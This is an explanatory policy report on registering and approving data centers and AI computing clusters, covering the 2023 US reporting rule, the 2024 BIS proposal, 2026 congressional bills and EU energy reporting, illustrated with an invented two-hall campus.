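# Registering and approving data centers and their AI computing clusters

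## Data centers, clusters, and the difference between registering and approving them

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that supplies power, cooling and network connections to computers. Governments have recently begun to require companies that run data centers to declare them to a single authority, and AI policy researchers have proposed that companies also declare the specialised chips they use to train and run AI models. Some of these rules only create a register. Others require the authority's approval before a company may build a site, connect it to the grid, install chips or switch it on. The motives also vary, since an energy ministry may want to know how much electricity data centers use, a grid planner may want to know which announced projects will be built, and a security agency may want to know who has enough computing power to train an advanced AI model.

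Most of what happens in data centers has little to do with AI. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, lists online banking, e-mail, games and video streaming among the main uses. It estimates that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide with a capacity of at least 0.1 megawatts (MW). Only 335 to 1,325 had a capacity above 10 MW, which was enough at the time to host a large AI training run, and few of those did. Both ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals, and they are wide because companies that build data centers for their own use publish little about them.

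Large-scale AI work takes place in clusters. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task, such as training a single model, and one data center may hold several clusters beside thousands of unrelated servers. The term is imprecise. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) applies it to any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if the machines are in different places. A law that registers data centers will therefore produce a different list from one that registers clusters.

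### Operator, owner and user

The operator is the company that runs the data center day to day. It does not always own the computers, and their owner does not always use them. In the simplest arrangement that Pilz and Heim describe, one company owns the building and the machines and uses them for its own work. A large cloud company also owns both, but rents out computing time over the internet. In a colocation data center, the operator provides the hall, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own computers. A tenant may itself be a cloud company with its own customers, in which case the landlord, the chip owner and the AI developer are three different companies.

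Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI computing, notes that most frontier developers (the companies that train the most advanced models) do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Because ownership reveals little about who uses the chips, Epoch AI later added separate estimates for five leading developers, which it announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

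Each company knows different things, which matters a good deal when a legislator decides who should fill in the form.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it normally does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a colocation hall | Power draw, cooling load, network lines into the building, name of the tenant | What the tenant computes; the exact chips, unless the tenant discloses them |
| Chip owner that rents out computing time | Number and type of chips, the customer's name and payment details, hours of use, traffic between machines | The customer's code and data |
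| User | The model, the training data, the purpose | Often even the location of the data center |

The middle row draws on *Governing Through the Cloud*, for which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies. They conclude that a provider can probably tell a large training run from other work without opening the customer's files. Training keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. In one experiment they cite, a classifier sorted AI workloads by type with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that a 5 percent error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also warn that a customer trying to avoid detection could disguise its work or split it among several providers.

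### Why AI policy turned to hardware

The current case for governing AI through computing hardware comes from a few papers published in 2023 and 2024. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find four advantages. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can deny others access, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable, since they can be counted and their speeds looked up. Finally, few firms make them. At the time, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML built the machines TSMC depended on. Chip design has since become somewhat less concentrated. Epoch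 AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips it designed itself.

Sastry and colleagues consider computing power worth counting because models have improved predictably as developers used more of it in training. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Chip performance for a given price doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth had to come from larger and more expensive clusters, which an authority can find and list.

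A list of sites gives little information about how they are used, however. The same authors concede that most large data centers hold general-purpose machines, that a determined owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that even correctly identifying an AI data center does not show which models run there. They therefore discuss further measures, including reports from cloud companies on very large training runs and an international registry where chip makers and resellers would record every transfer of an advanced chip.

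Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting time on them through the cloud. They proposed a scheme borrowed from banking, in which cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer above a threshold of computing use, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. They preferred this to a ban on cloud access partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Heim and colleagues extended the idea so that providers would also help check what developers tell the government and refuse service to those who break the rules. They recommended outside scrutiny where the cloud company and the AI developer are one firm or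 close partners, because both gain from a false report.

In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew a gloomier conclusion, in a passage that Sastry and colleagues quote. They wrote that nuclear weapons were physical objects that inspectors could count, but that the main advances in AI take place in people's minds. The two views are close, since inspectors can still count chips even as ideas improve. They differ on how quickly better ideas reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs.

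*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 clusters, finds that performance doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. The largest sites have therefore become easier to see. But *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that uses 43,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in three years at the slowest rate, or about 700 in one year at the fastest. An authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and at some point the clusters that mattered would be too small and too numerous to monitor.

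Other recent criticism concerns what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that developers now get better results by spending more computing power on inference (running a finished model), for instance by letting the model reason longer or make many attempts. A threshold on training misses this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing power. Methods like these, which need less computing power, are a problem for both a register of sites and a threshold on training runs. Inference is a smaller problem for the register than for the threshold, since chips that only run models still take up floor space and draw power.

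### Measuring the size of a site

Rules for data centers measure size in megawatts, number of chips, operations per second or, less often, memory. Megawatts are the easiest figure to obtain because the grid company needs it anyway, but power can be measured in more than one way. IT power demand is the electricity drawn by the computers alone. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, and Epoch AI puts it 20 to 50 percent above IT power for the AI data centers in its database. Epoch AI also reports that actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A site could be above a threshold on one of these measures and below it on another.

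To get from power to chips one needs the demand of a single chip with its share of everything else. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server, storage and network equipment, and then by the ratio of facility power to IT power. For Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip, with a rating of 700 watts and an efficient site at a ratio of 1.1, this gives

0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.1 ≈ 1.4 kW per chip.

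Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, comes close to this estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that it used 200,000 chips and 300 MW in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. With a less efficient ratio of 1.3, the estimate rises to almost 1.7 kW.

Speed follows from the number of chips. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s) on numbers stored at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, so a threshold in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless it names the precision. It is also easy to confuse FLOP/s, which describes a machine, with FLOP, the total number of operations in a piece of work:

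total FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so megawatts are a poor guide to computing capacity over time. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the H100 had fallen below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. Analysts still convert the speed of other chips into H100-equivalents. The report's world total, 15 million H100-equivalents drawing a little over 10 gigawatts, works out nearer to 0.7 kW per unit than to the 1.4 kW used in the older conversion. A hall that opens today may well have twice the computing power that the older conversion suggests.

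### An example campus

To make the rules easier to compare, later sections apply each of them to the same invented site. It is a campus with two halls and one operator. The tenant of both halls is an AI company that owns the chips and uses them itself. Hall A is running. Hall B has a grid connection agreement but no building permit. All power figures are for the facility at full load, and the chips are H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

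| | Hall A (running) | Hall B (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 60 MW | 200 MW |
| IT power demand | about 55 MW | about 182 MW |
| Number of H100s | about 43,000 | about 143,000 |
| Peak speed at 16-bit precision | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Chip memory | 3.4 petabytes | 11.4 petabytes |

If the tenant achieves 34 percent of peak speed, the rate Heim and colleagues assume in one example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 80 days in Hall A and 24 days in Hall B. Together the halls would hold just under 1 percent of the world's H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at 20 million.

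Here the developer rents directly from the operator, with no cloud company in between, so it isn't obvious who would carry out the customer checks described above. The operator knows the power bill, but only the tenant knows which chips are installed, and the tenant is the company a regulator would want to check.

### Registration, advance notice and approval

Registration requires a company to give an authority specified facts about a site. The company does not need the authority's consent, and it is penalized only if it fails to report or gives false information. A duty to keep records is weaker still, because the company hands over the information only on request. Advance notice requires the company to report a step, such as the start of construction or the delivery of chips, before taking it. This gives the authority time to ask questions or use its powers under other laws, but no power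 to refuse. Where approval is required, the company may not build, connect, equip or run the site without the authority's consent. How much a refusal costs the company depends heavily on which of these four steps it blocks.

Critics fear that licences for large-scale computing would create barriers to new competitors, concentrate power, and lead regulators to serve the largest firms. These objections, which Sastry and colleagues summarise, are familiar from other industries. Registration also carries a risk, because a complete list of a country's AI clusters would be an attractive target for spies. Heim and colleagues nevertheless see a possible role for licensing computing providers, as some countries license the operators of critical infrastructure, if governments come to rely on those providers to screen AI developers.

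Five questions bring out the differences between one rule and another:

1. Who must make the declaration?
2. Above what size does the duty apply?
3. What must the company disclose?
4. What may the authority refuse?
5. How does the rule treat existing and planned sites?

On the example campus, the answers interact. If the duty falls on the operator, the authority will learn about the campus's power but perhaps nothing about its chips. A threshold of 100 MW per building would cover only Hall B, while the same threshold for the whole campus would cover both halls once the second is complete. The 2023 US threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second falls between the computing capacities of the two halls, whereas a draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover a single room drawing about 22 kW.

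Hall B shows why the fifth question needs an exact answer. If a planned site counts from its building permit, Hall B is not yet on the authority's list, although its grid connection is already agreed. If it counts from the grid agreement, the authority learns of it earlier, but the list will also include projects that nobody ever builds. The consequences could be more severe for Hall A, because its chips are already installed and working. A rule that requires approval only before construction would not affect it, but one that requires approval to operate could shut it down.

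## The United States' reporting rule for large clusters, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI policy. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. First, companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of safety tests. The term means large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Second, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they did not develop models.

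For clusters, the rule required only registration. Commerce could not refuse a cluster or attach conditions to it, although it could already refuse to license exports of the same chips to some buyers abroad. The duty to report applied to the chips rather than the building, so on the example campus the tenant would have reported, because it owns the chips. The operator probably would not have had to report, though a strict official might have argued that a landlord "possesses" the 43,000 chips on its premises.

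The same section required Commerce to propose rules making cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a very large model on their machines. This was a narrower version of the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed in the same year, and it was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. From the combined reports, Commerce would have learned who owned large clusters, who developed large models, and which foreign customers rented machines to train very large models. An American company that rented a large cluster for anything other than a very large model would not have appeared in any of the reports.

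### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Commerce was free to set its own technical conditions. Until it did, an interim definition covered clusters with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be in a single data center and connected "transitively" by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, so two machines counted as connected if fast links joined both to a third.

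Dividing 10²⁰ by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips that reach the threshold. For the H100 at 16-bit precision this is

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The number halves at the H100's 8-bit speed. The chip can also skip multiplications by zero when half of a model's weights are zero in a regular pattern. This feature is called sparsity, and Nvidia advertises a speed with it that is twice the ordinary 8-bit figure. The power column below uses the example campus's 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

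| Speed used | Operations per second, one H100 | Chips needed for 10²⁰ | Facility power | Capacity of Hall A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | about 101,000 | about 141 MW | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 | about 71 MW | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | about 25,300 | about 35 MW | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

Hall B is above the threshold on every row. Hall A, with 43,000 chips, is below it at 16 bits and slightly below it at 8 bits, so its tenant would have had to report only if the sparsity figure applied.

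The order states no bit width, so it does not settle which figure to use. The words "theoretical maximum" and the mention of integer operations both suggest the highest number on the data sheet, since AI chips mostly perform integer arithmetic at low precision. But the capacity also has to be "for training AI", and developers use sparsity mainly to run finished models, which suggests excluding it from the figure. A cautious lawyer would have advised the tenant of Hall A to report, though the tenant could also have defended not reporting. The readings differ fourfold, so two companies with identical halls might have reached opposite conclusions in good faith.

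A cluster below the order's reporting threshold could also train a model that had to be reported. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Hall A, which is well below the cluster threshold, could perform that many in 80 days at the rate assumed earlier. Commerce would still have learned of the training, because the tenant is itself the developer. If the tenant rented the hall to someone else, Commerce would have depended on that customer's report alone.

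### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). It gave the public one month to comment. The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but changed what went into it:

- Companies would calculate the maximum "without sparsity".
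- A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, which is also how chip makers count. Counting the pair as one would have doubled the number of chips needed.
- The network threshold would rise from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster wired at 200 gigabits would have counted under the order but not under the rule.
- The machines would no longer have to stand in a single data center.

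Once sparsity was excluded, Hall A would have been exempt at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Which precision to use remained unsettled. A hall with 70,000 H100s would have been reportable at 8 bits but exempt at 16, and newer Nvidia chips that also compute with 4-bit numbers would have widened the gap between the highest and lowest performance figures.

Dropping the single-building condition closed a loophole. Under the order, an owner could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites joined by a fast link. The change also meant that Hall A could become reportable if the tenant connected it to the neighbouring hall with links above 300 gigabits per second, because the two halls would then form one cluster of about 186,000 chips.

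The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (and their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted as companies. The duty applied regardless of where the chips were, so an American company would have had to report a cluster in Norway.

Reporting would have worked in two stages. A covered company would e-mail BIS on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January, listing any reportable activity it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answers and seven days to clarify them if asked. A company with nothing new to report would send a confirmation each quarter, and after seven in a row it could stop sending them.

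Quarterly notices covering the next six months give the authority between three and six months' warning of a planned cluster. If the tenant of Hall B intended to take possession of its chips on 1 March, the cluster would first appear in the notice of the previous 15 October. That warning is short compared with the time needed to plan and build a 200 MW hall. The rule would have covered "developing" a cluster as well as acquiring one. BIS did not define "developing", but the warning would have been longer if development began with construction.

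The proposed rule was even less clear about existing clusters. Under the order, possessing a cluster was enough to trigger the duty to report. The introduction to the proposed rule repeated this, but the operative text listed only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession". A company that had installed its cluster before the rule took effect and added nothing afterwards could have argued that it was not engaged in any reportable activity. A register based on that text might therefore have missed the largest clusters of its first year.

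BIS also said little about what it would ask a cluster owner. Its questions had to cover four topics: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of model weights, results of tests in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The first three concern only models, and the fourth is a catch-all. The list omitted the location and total computing power of clusters, which the order itself required companies to report. BIS could have asked for them anyway because the list was open-ended, but a company that owned a cluster and trained no models would have received questions written mainly for model developers.

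BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. The lower bound of zero is odd, because BIS had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. It suggests that BIS saw the rule as preparation for future clusters. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips and would have exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision if its chips were at least as fast as the H100.

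### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law on AI clusters, so Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress had enacted during the Korean War to keep industry able to supply the armed forces. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure.

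BIS argued that American defense suppliers would need general-purpose AI models. Manufacturers of military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI, general-purpose models could make their products considerably better, and other countries were working to build such models into their own weapons. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing these models, planned to, or owned the hardware to do so, so that it could decide whether to stimulate development. The government also needed to know how safe and secure the models were before suppliers relied on them, and to prepare suppliers for enemies who use similar models.

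This argument mentions clusters only in a single phrase about hardware. The rest of it is about models, as were the objections. But BIS could have made a stronger case for reporting on clusters than on safety tests, because the Act's industry studies have always done something close to counting the country's productive equipment.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, and asked BIS to withdraw it. It warned that the rule would burden developers and put confidential business information at risk. It also argued that the Act is for emergencies and for purposes directly tied to defense production, according to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). Several prominent Republican officials had made similar complaints about the executive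 order behind the rule. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* treated both the order and Biden's use of the Act against drug shortages as overreaches, and urged Congress to reconsider the law's limits.

Unease about section 705 predated the AI rule. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he complained that peacetime surveys under the section intruded on private business. Commerce had normally used the section for single studies of one industry, including AI in 1994, whereas the new reporting duty would have continued indefinitely. The rule would also have made reporting automatic. Under the existing regulations, as Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* pointed out, nobody had to respond until BIS sent a survey.

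Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the objections were reasonable policy arguments but weak legal ones. The Act does not require surveys to end, nor does it limit the government to using its powers to increase military production. Presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. He also cited Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who had predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would cause controversy but considered the authority clear and strong.

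No court ruled on whether the reporting rule was legal. The leading AI developers had the best standing to sue, but they did not object to reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted standardised questions limited to national security, and restrictions on how the government could use the answers. Their acceptance is better evidence that the rule's burden was modest than that the rule was legal, since these companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

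When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared to threaten Anthropic with the Act in 2026, an analysis in Lawfare noted that Biden's order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But the order had used only the Act's power to collect information. Hegseth's threat seemed to concern Title I, which lets the government compel a company to accept and prioritise its contracts, and the order set no precedent for that.

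### What happened after January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule, so no company ever had to send it quarterly reports. Bullock had expected some amended version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration changed course.

Commerce did collect some information before then. On 26 January 2024, just inside the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule refers to companies that completed the survey and would have excused them from repeating their answers, so at least some replied. BIS said the answers responded to all of section 4.2(a), which includes the duty to report clusters. But BIS had chosen the recipients because they developed or planned to develop models, so a company that owned a large cluster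 and only rented it out may not have received the survey.

The Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. This protects a list of clusters from spies and competitors, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell how many clusters companies declared, or how they calculated capacity while the order's text was ambiguous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards the order as proof that governments can administer reporting based on computing power and reporting by cloud companies. One survey of selected developers seems too little to support this, and the order only told Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies. The paper more convincingly observes that the system relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment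 on the 2024 rule, had suggested partly remedying this with a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could also report.

Revoking the order did not remove section 705, so another president could send a similar survey. The maximum fine for refusing to supply information under the Act is only $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview of a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would raise it to $100,000. The bill would also extend until 2031 the parts of the Act that were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The administration was still turning to the Act in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

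### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress took up data centers again in 2026, but were now more concerned with electricity, water and local consent. Representative LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026*, H.R. 8488, on 23 April. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, S.5054, on 21 July.

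| | S.5054 (Warner) | H.R. 8488 (McIver) |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Operator | Developer, operator and owner, in one joint statement |
| Size | Power demand of 25 MW or more, with or without AI | None; any "AI-focused" data center |
| Recipient | Energy Department and Environmental Protection Agency, or a state that elects to collect the reports | Local elected officials and the public |
| Content | Water, electricity, backup power, emissions, distance rules for neighbouring property | Location, resources needed, environmental impact |
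| Power to refuse | None | None |
| Planned sites | 180 days before operations start | 180 days before the first "definitive step" |
| Existing sites | 180 days after enactment, then every year | No separate duty |

Neither bill would require a chip count or a figure for computing power. S.5054 mentions graphics chips only in its tax provisions, which would deny an accelerated write-off to AI data centers without a high environmental rating. A site would count as an AI data center if it had at least one such chip and at least 20 percent of the facility was used for AI. H.R. 8488 identifies the sites it covers by their "high-density clusters" of AI chips. The "resources needed" to establish a site could be read to include its chips, but the bill would not require a number.

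Warner's bill would still reveal much about computing capacity. Operators would report peak electricity demand and the average ratio of facility power to IT power, and the two agencies would publish both. Anyone could then estimate the number of H100s in Hall A, though the estimate would be wrong if the hall held newer chips or ordinary servers. Because 25 MW is enough for only about 18,000 H100s, the bill would also cover many sites far below the 2023 threshold, and anyone could look them up. Commerce's confidential reports would have been more exact but would have covered only a few clusters.

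For a regulator who wants early warning, the two bills differ most in when disclosure is due. Under S.5054, the operator of Hall B would send its estimates half a year before opening, when the building was nearly finished. H.R. 8488 would require disclosure at least 180 days before a definitive step. Definitive steps include a land purchase, a final site plan, a firm order for large generators and a binding agreement with an electric utility for the high-voltage supply. Hall B has such a utility agreement, so its disclosure should have come at least 180 days before signing. H.R. 8488 is meant to inform communities before companies finalise their deals, according to *McIver Introduces Bill to Stop Surprise AI Data Center Development* (Office of Rep. LaMonica McIver, 2026). Its definition of an owner includes whoever owns the "computing assets", which would cover the tenant as well as the landlord.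 However, the disclosures would be local press releases, and no federal agency would have to compile them into a list.

Both bills restrict confidentiality agreements, which data center developers often ask local governments and utilities to sign. S.5054 would void these agreements where they block a required disclosure, and would let the two federal agencies, or a participating state, request the same information directly from the utility. This would add the outside check that the 2024 rule lacked, at least for electricity and water. Its penalties would also be far larger, at up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for deliberate failure or false reports. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), found that the bill names no federal body to collect these penalties in states that do not enforce the rules themselves.

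Warner put his requirements for AI models in a separate bill, S.5061. Developers of the most capable models would have to register them with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. The bill defines these models by their abilities and sets no threshold of computing power. Under the two Warner bills, the government would know about large data center buildings and advanced models, but it would still have no register of who owns the computing clusters in those buildings.

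None of these bills has become law. H.R. 8488 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and King & Spalding considered the Warner bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. A smaller proposal, the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026*, reached the House on 30 July. It would have the Commerce Department survey data centers again, this time about the resources they consume.

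## Energy registers in the European Union and California

The European Union and California have already passed laws of the kind Warner's bill proposes. Both require operators of large data centers to report their electricity use to a public authority every year, whatever the computers are used for. The laws are meant for energy planning, not for finding AI clusters. But operators in the EU have been filing reports since 2024, and their filings provide some evidence of how many companies fill in such a register, and how well.

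### The European reporting duty

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023 requires member states to make data center owners and operators publish energy performance figures, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. It also provides for a European database. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which applies to data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW).

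Installed IT power demand is the sum of the rated power of the servers, storage and network machines in the computer rooms, so a new hall with space for many more machines may fall below the threshold. An operator that cannot work out the sum may instead report the load that the building's power and cooling can support. At the example campus's rate of about 1.27 kW of IT power per H100, 500 kW supports about 390 chips. The American threshold of 2023 was equivalent to more than 250 times as many chips at 16-bit precision.

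The operator files the report, even where another company owns the building. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and the second by 15 May 2025, and 15 May has been the deadline every year since. Each report covers the previous calendar year. Where a country has its own reporting scheme, the operator files there and the data go on to the European database. An industry association's guide, EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, sorts the 31 required items into four groups:

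| Group | Items | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Site and operation | 7 | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data center, opening date, backup for power and cooling |
| Energy and sustainability | 18 | Installed IT power, floor area, energy used in total and by the computers, water, reused heat, renewable energy |
| Computing capacity | 2 | A performance score for servers, storage in petabytes |
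| Data traffic | 4 | Available bandwidth and actual traffic, in and out |

The server score is the item in this list that comes closest to measuring computing power. Operators add up their servers' results on SERT, a standard benchmark, and may look up each result by the model of the server's central processor. They need only count servers installed since the regulation took effect. A team led by the consultancy EY analysed the first round of reports in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), and suspected that the score could not capture the computing power of servers built around graphics chips. The database's scores might therefore be meaningless for AI clusters, even if they are sound for a bank's servers.

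Officials could perhaps learn more from the traffic figures. A site that draws tens of megawatts but exchanges hardly any data with the outside world is probably training models. This pattern would be harder to see if other tenants shared the building or if the cluster also served finished models to users.

Very little of this data reaches the public. The European Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU, but the Commission and member states must keep all data on individual sites confidential. They may publish a country's average for one type or size of site only if at least three sites fall into the category. National totals for power, energy and water have no such minimum, so a total for Malta, which had only one reporting site in the first round, would have been that site's own figure. Under the directive, operators are also expected to publish figures themselves,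 but they can withhold whatever the law protects as secret. They must still send the withheld figures to the authorities, according to the Green Web Foundation, a campaign group.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 goes further than the EU rules by lowering the threshold to 300 kW, or about 235 H100s, and setting standards for the sites it covers. According to the European Commission's assessment, data centers that opened before July 2026 must reduce their ratio of total energy to IT energy to 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Those that open later must reuse part of their waste heat, starting at 10 percent and rising to 20 percent for sites opening from July 2028. German operators therefore have a reason to exaggerate their performance that operators elsewhere in the EU mostly lack.

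### Buildings with many tenants

The regulation distinguishes colocation data centers from "enterprise" ones, which a company runs for its own needs, and "co-hosting" ones, where the operator also provides the machines. In the first round, 54 percent of sites were colocation, 29 percent enterprise and 16 percent co-hosting.

A colocation operator files one report for the whole building. Its own meters provide most of the energy figures, but it needs data from its tenants on servers and storage. The regulation lets it collect this data through an anonymous internal system, and extrapolate once it has data on 90 percent of the new equipment, measured by power. In the first two rounds, an operator that could not get enough data could also estimate, and state what share of the floor area its figures covered. That option no longer applied to the reports due in May 2026.

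The form has fields for the owner and operator of the data center but not for its tenants' names, so a tenant appears only if it also owns or runs the building.

On a campus, a smaller problem is deciding what counts as one data center. The operator must file separately for each data center, but a single data center may consist of a "group of structures". Two neighboring halls with one operator and one tenant could therefore count as one data center or two. If a cluster spans both halls, separate reports would show one large machine as two medium-sized sites.

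### How many sites have reported

By June 2025, the database held reports from 770 data centers for the first round. EY's team set this against an estimate of 2,199 data centers in the EU, which it took mainly from Data Center Map, an online directory. On that basis 35 percent had reported, with large differences between countries:

| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
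| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Finland | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Five more countries had only one or two reporting sites each. Cyprus, Slovakia and Slovenia had none, and Estonia sent ranges instead of figures, which the team could not use.

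The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 probably includes sites too small to have to report and leaves out sites whose owners never listed them in the voluntary directory. The 770 also include small sites. Only 608 declared more than 500 kW, and counting those alone would lower the share to 28 percent. The directory has also grown. Eunews (2026) reported that it listed almost 2,800 sites in August, including 418 in France, where EY's team had assumed 264. For the Netherlands, Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies and studies data centers, found that estimates from three sources ranged from 184 to 289. A reliable compliance rate would require a complete list of sites above the threshold, which the database was supposed to provide.

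Electricity use provides a second, rough check on the database's coverage. The 770 reporting sites used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 15 terawatt-hours in total. The International Energy Agency puts the consumption of all EU data centers at 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), an article in a Greek technology magazine. The database seems to account for only about 22 percent of that electricity, although its reports cover 2023 rather than 2024. If both estimates are roughly right, large sites are missing at least as often as small ones, which would make the database less useful for finding AI clusters. Only 55 sites declared more than 10 megawatts (MW), including 22 in Germany, 16 in France and four in Ireland.

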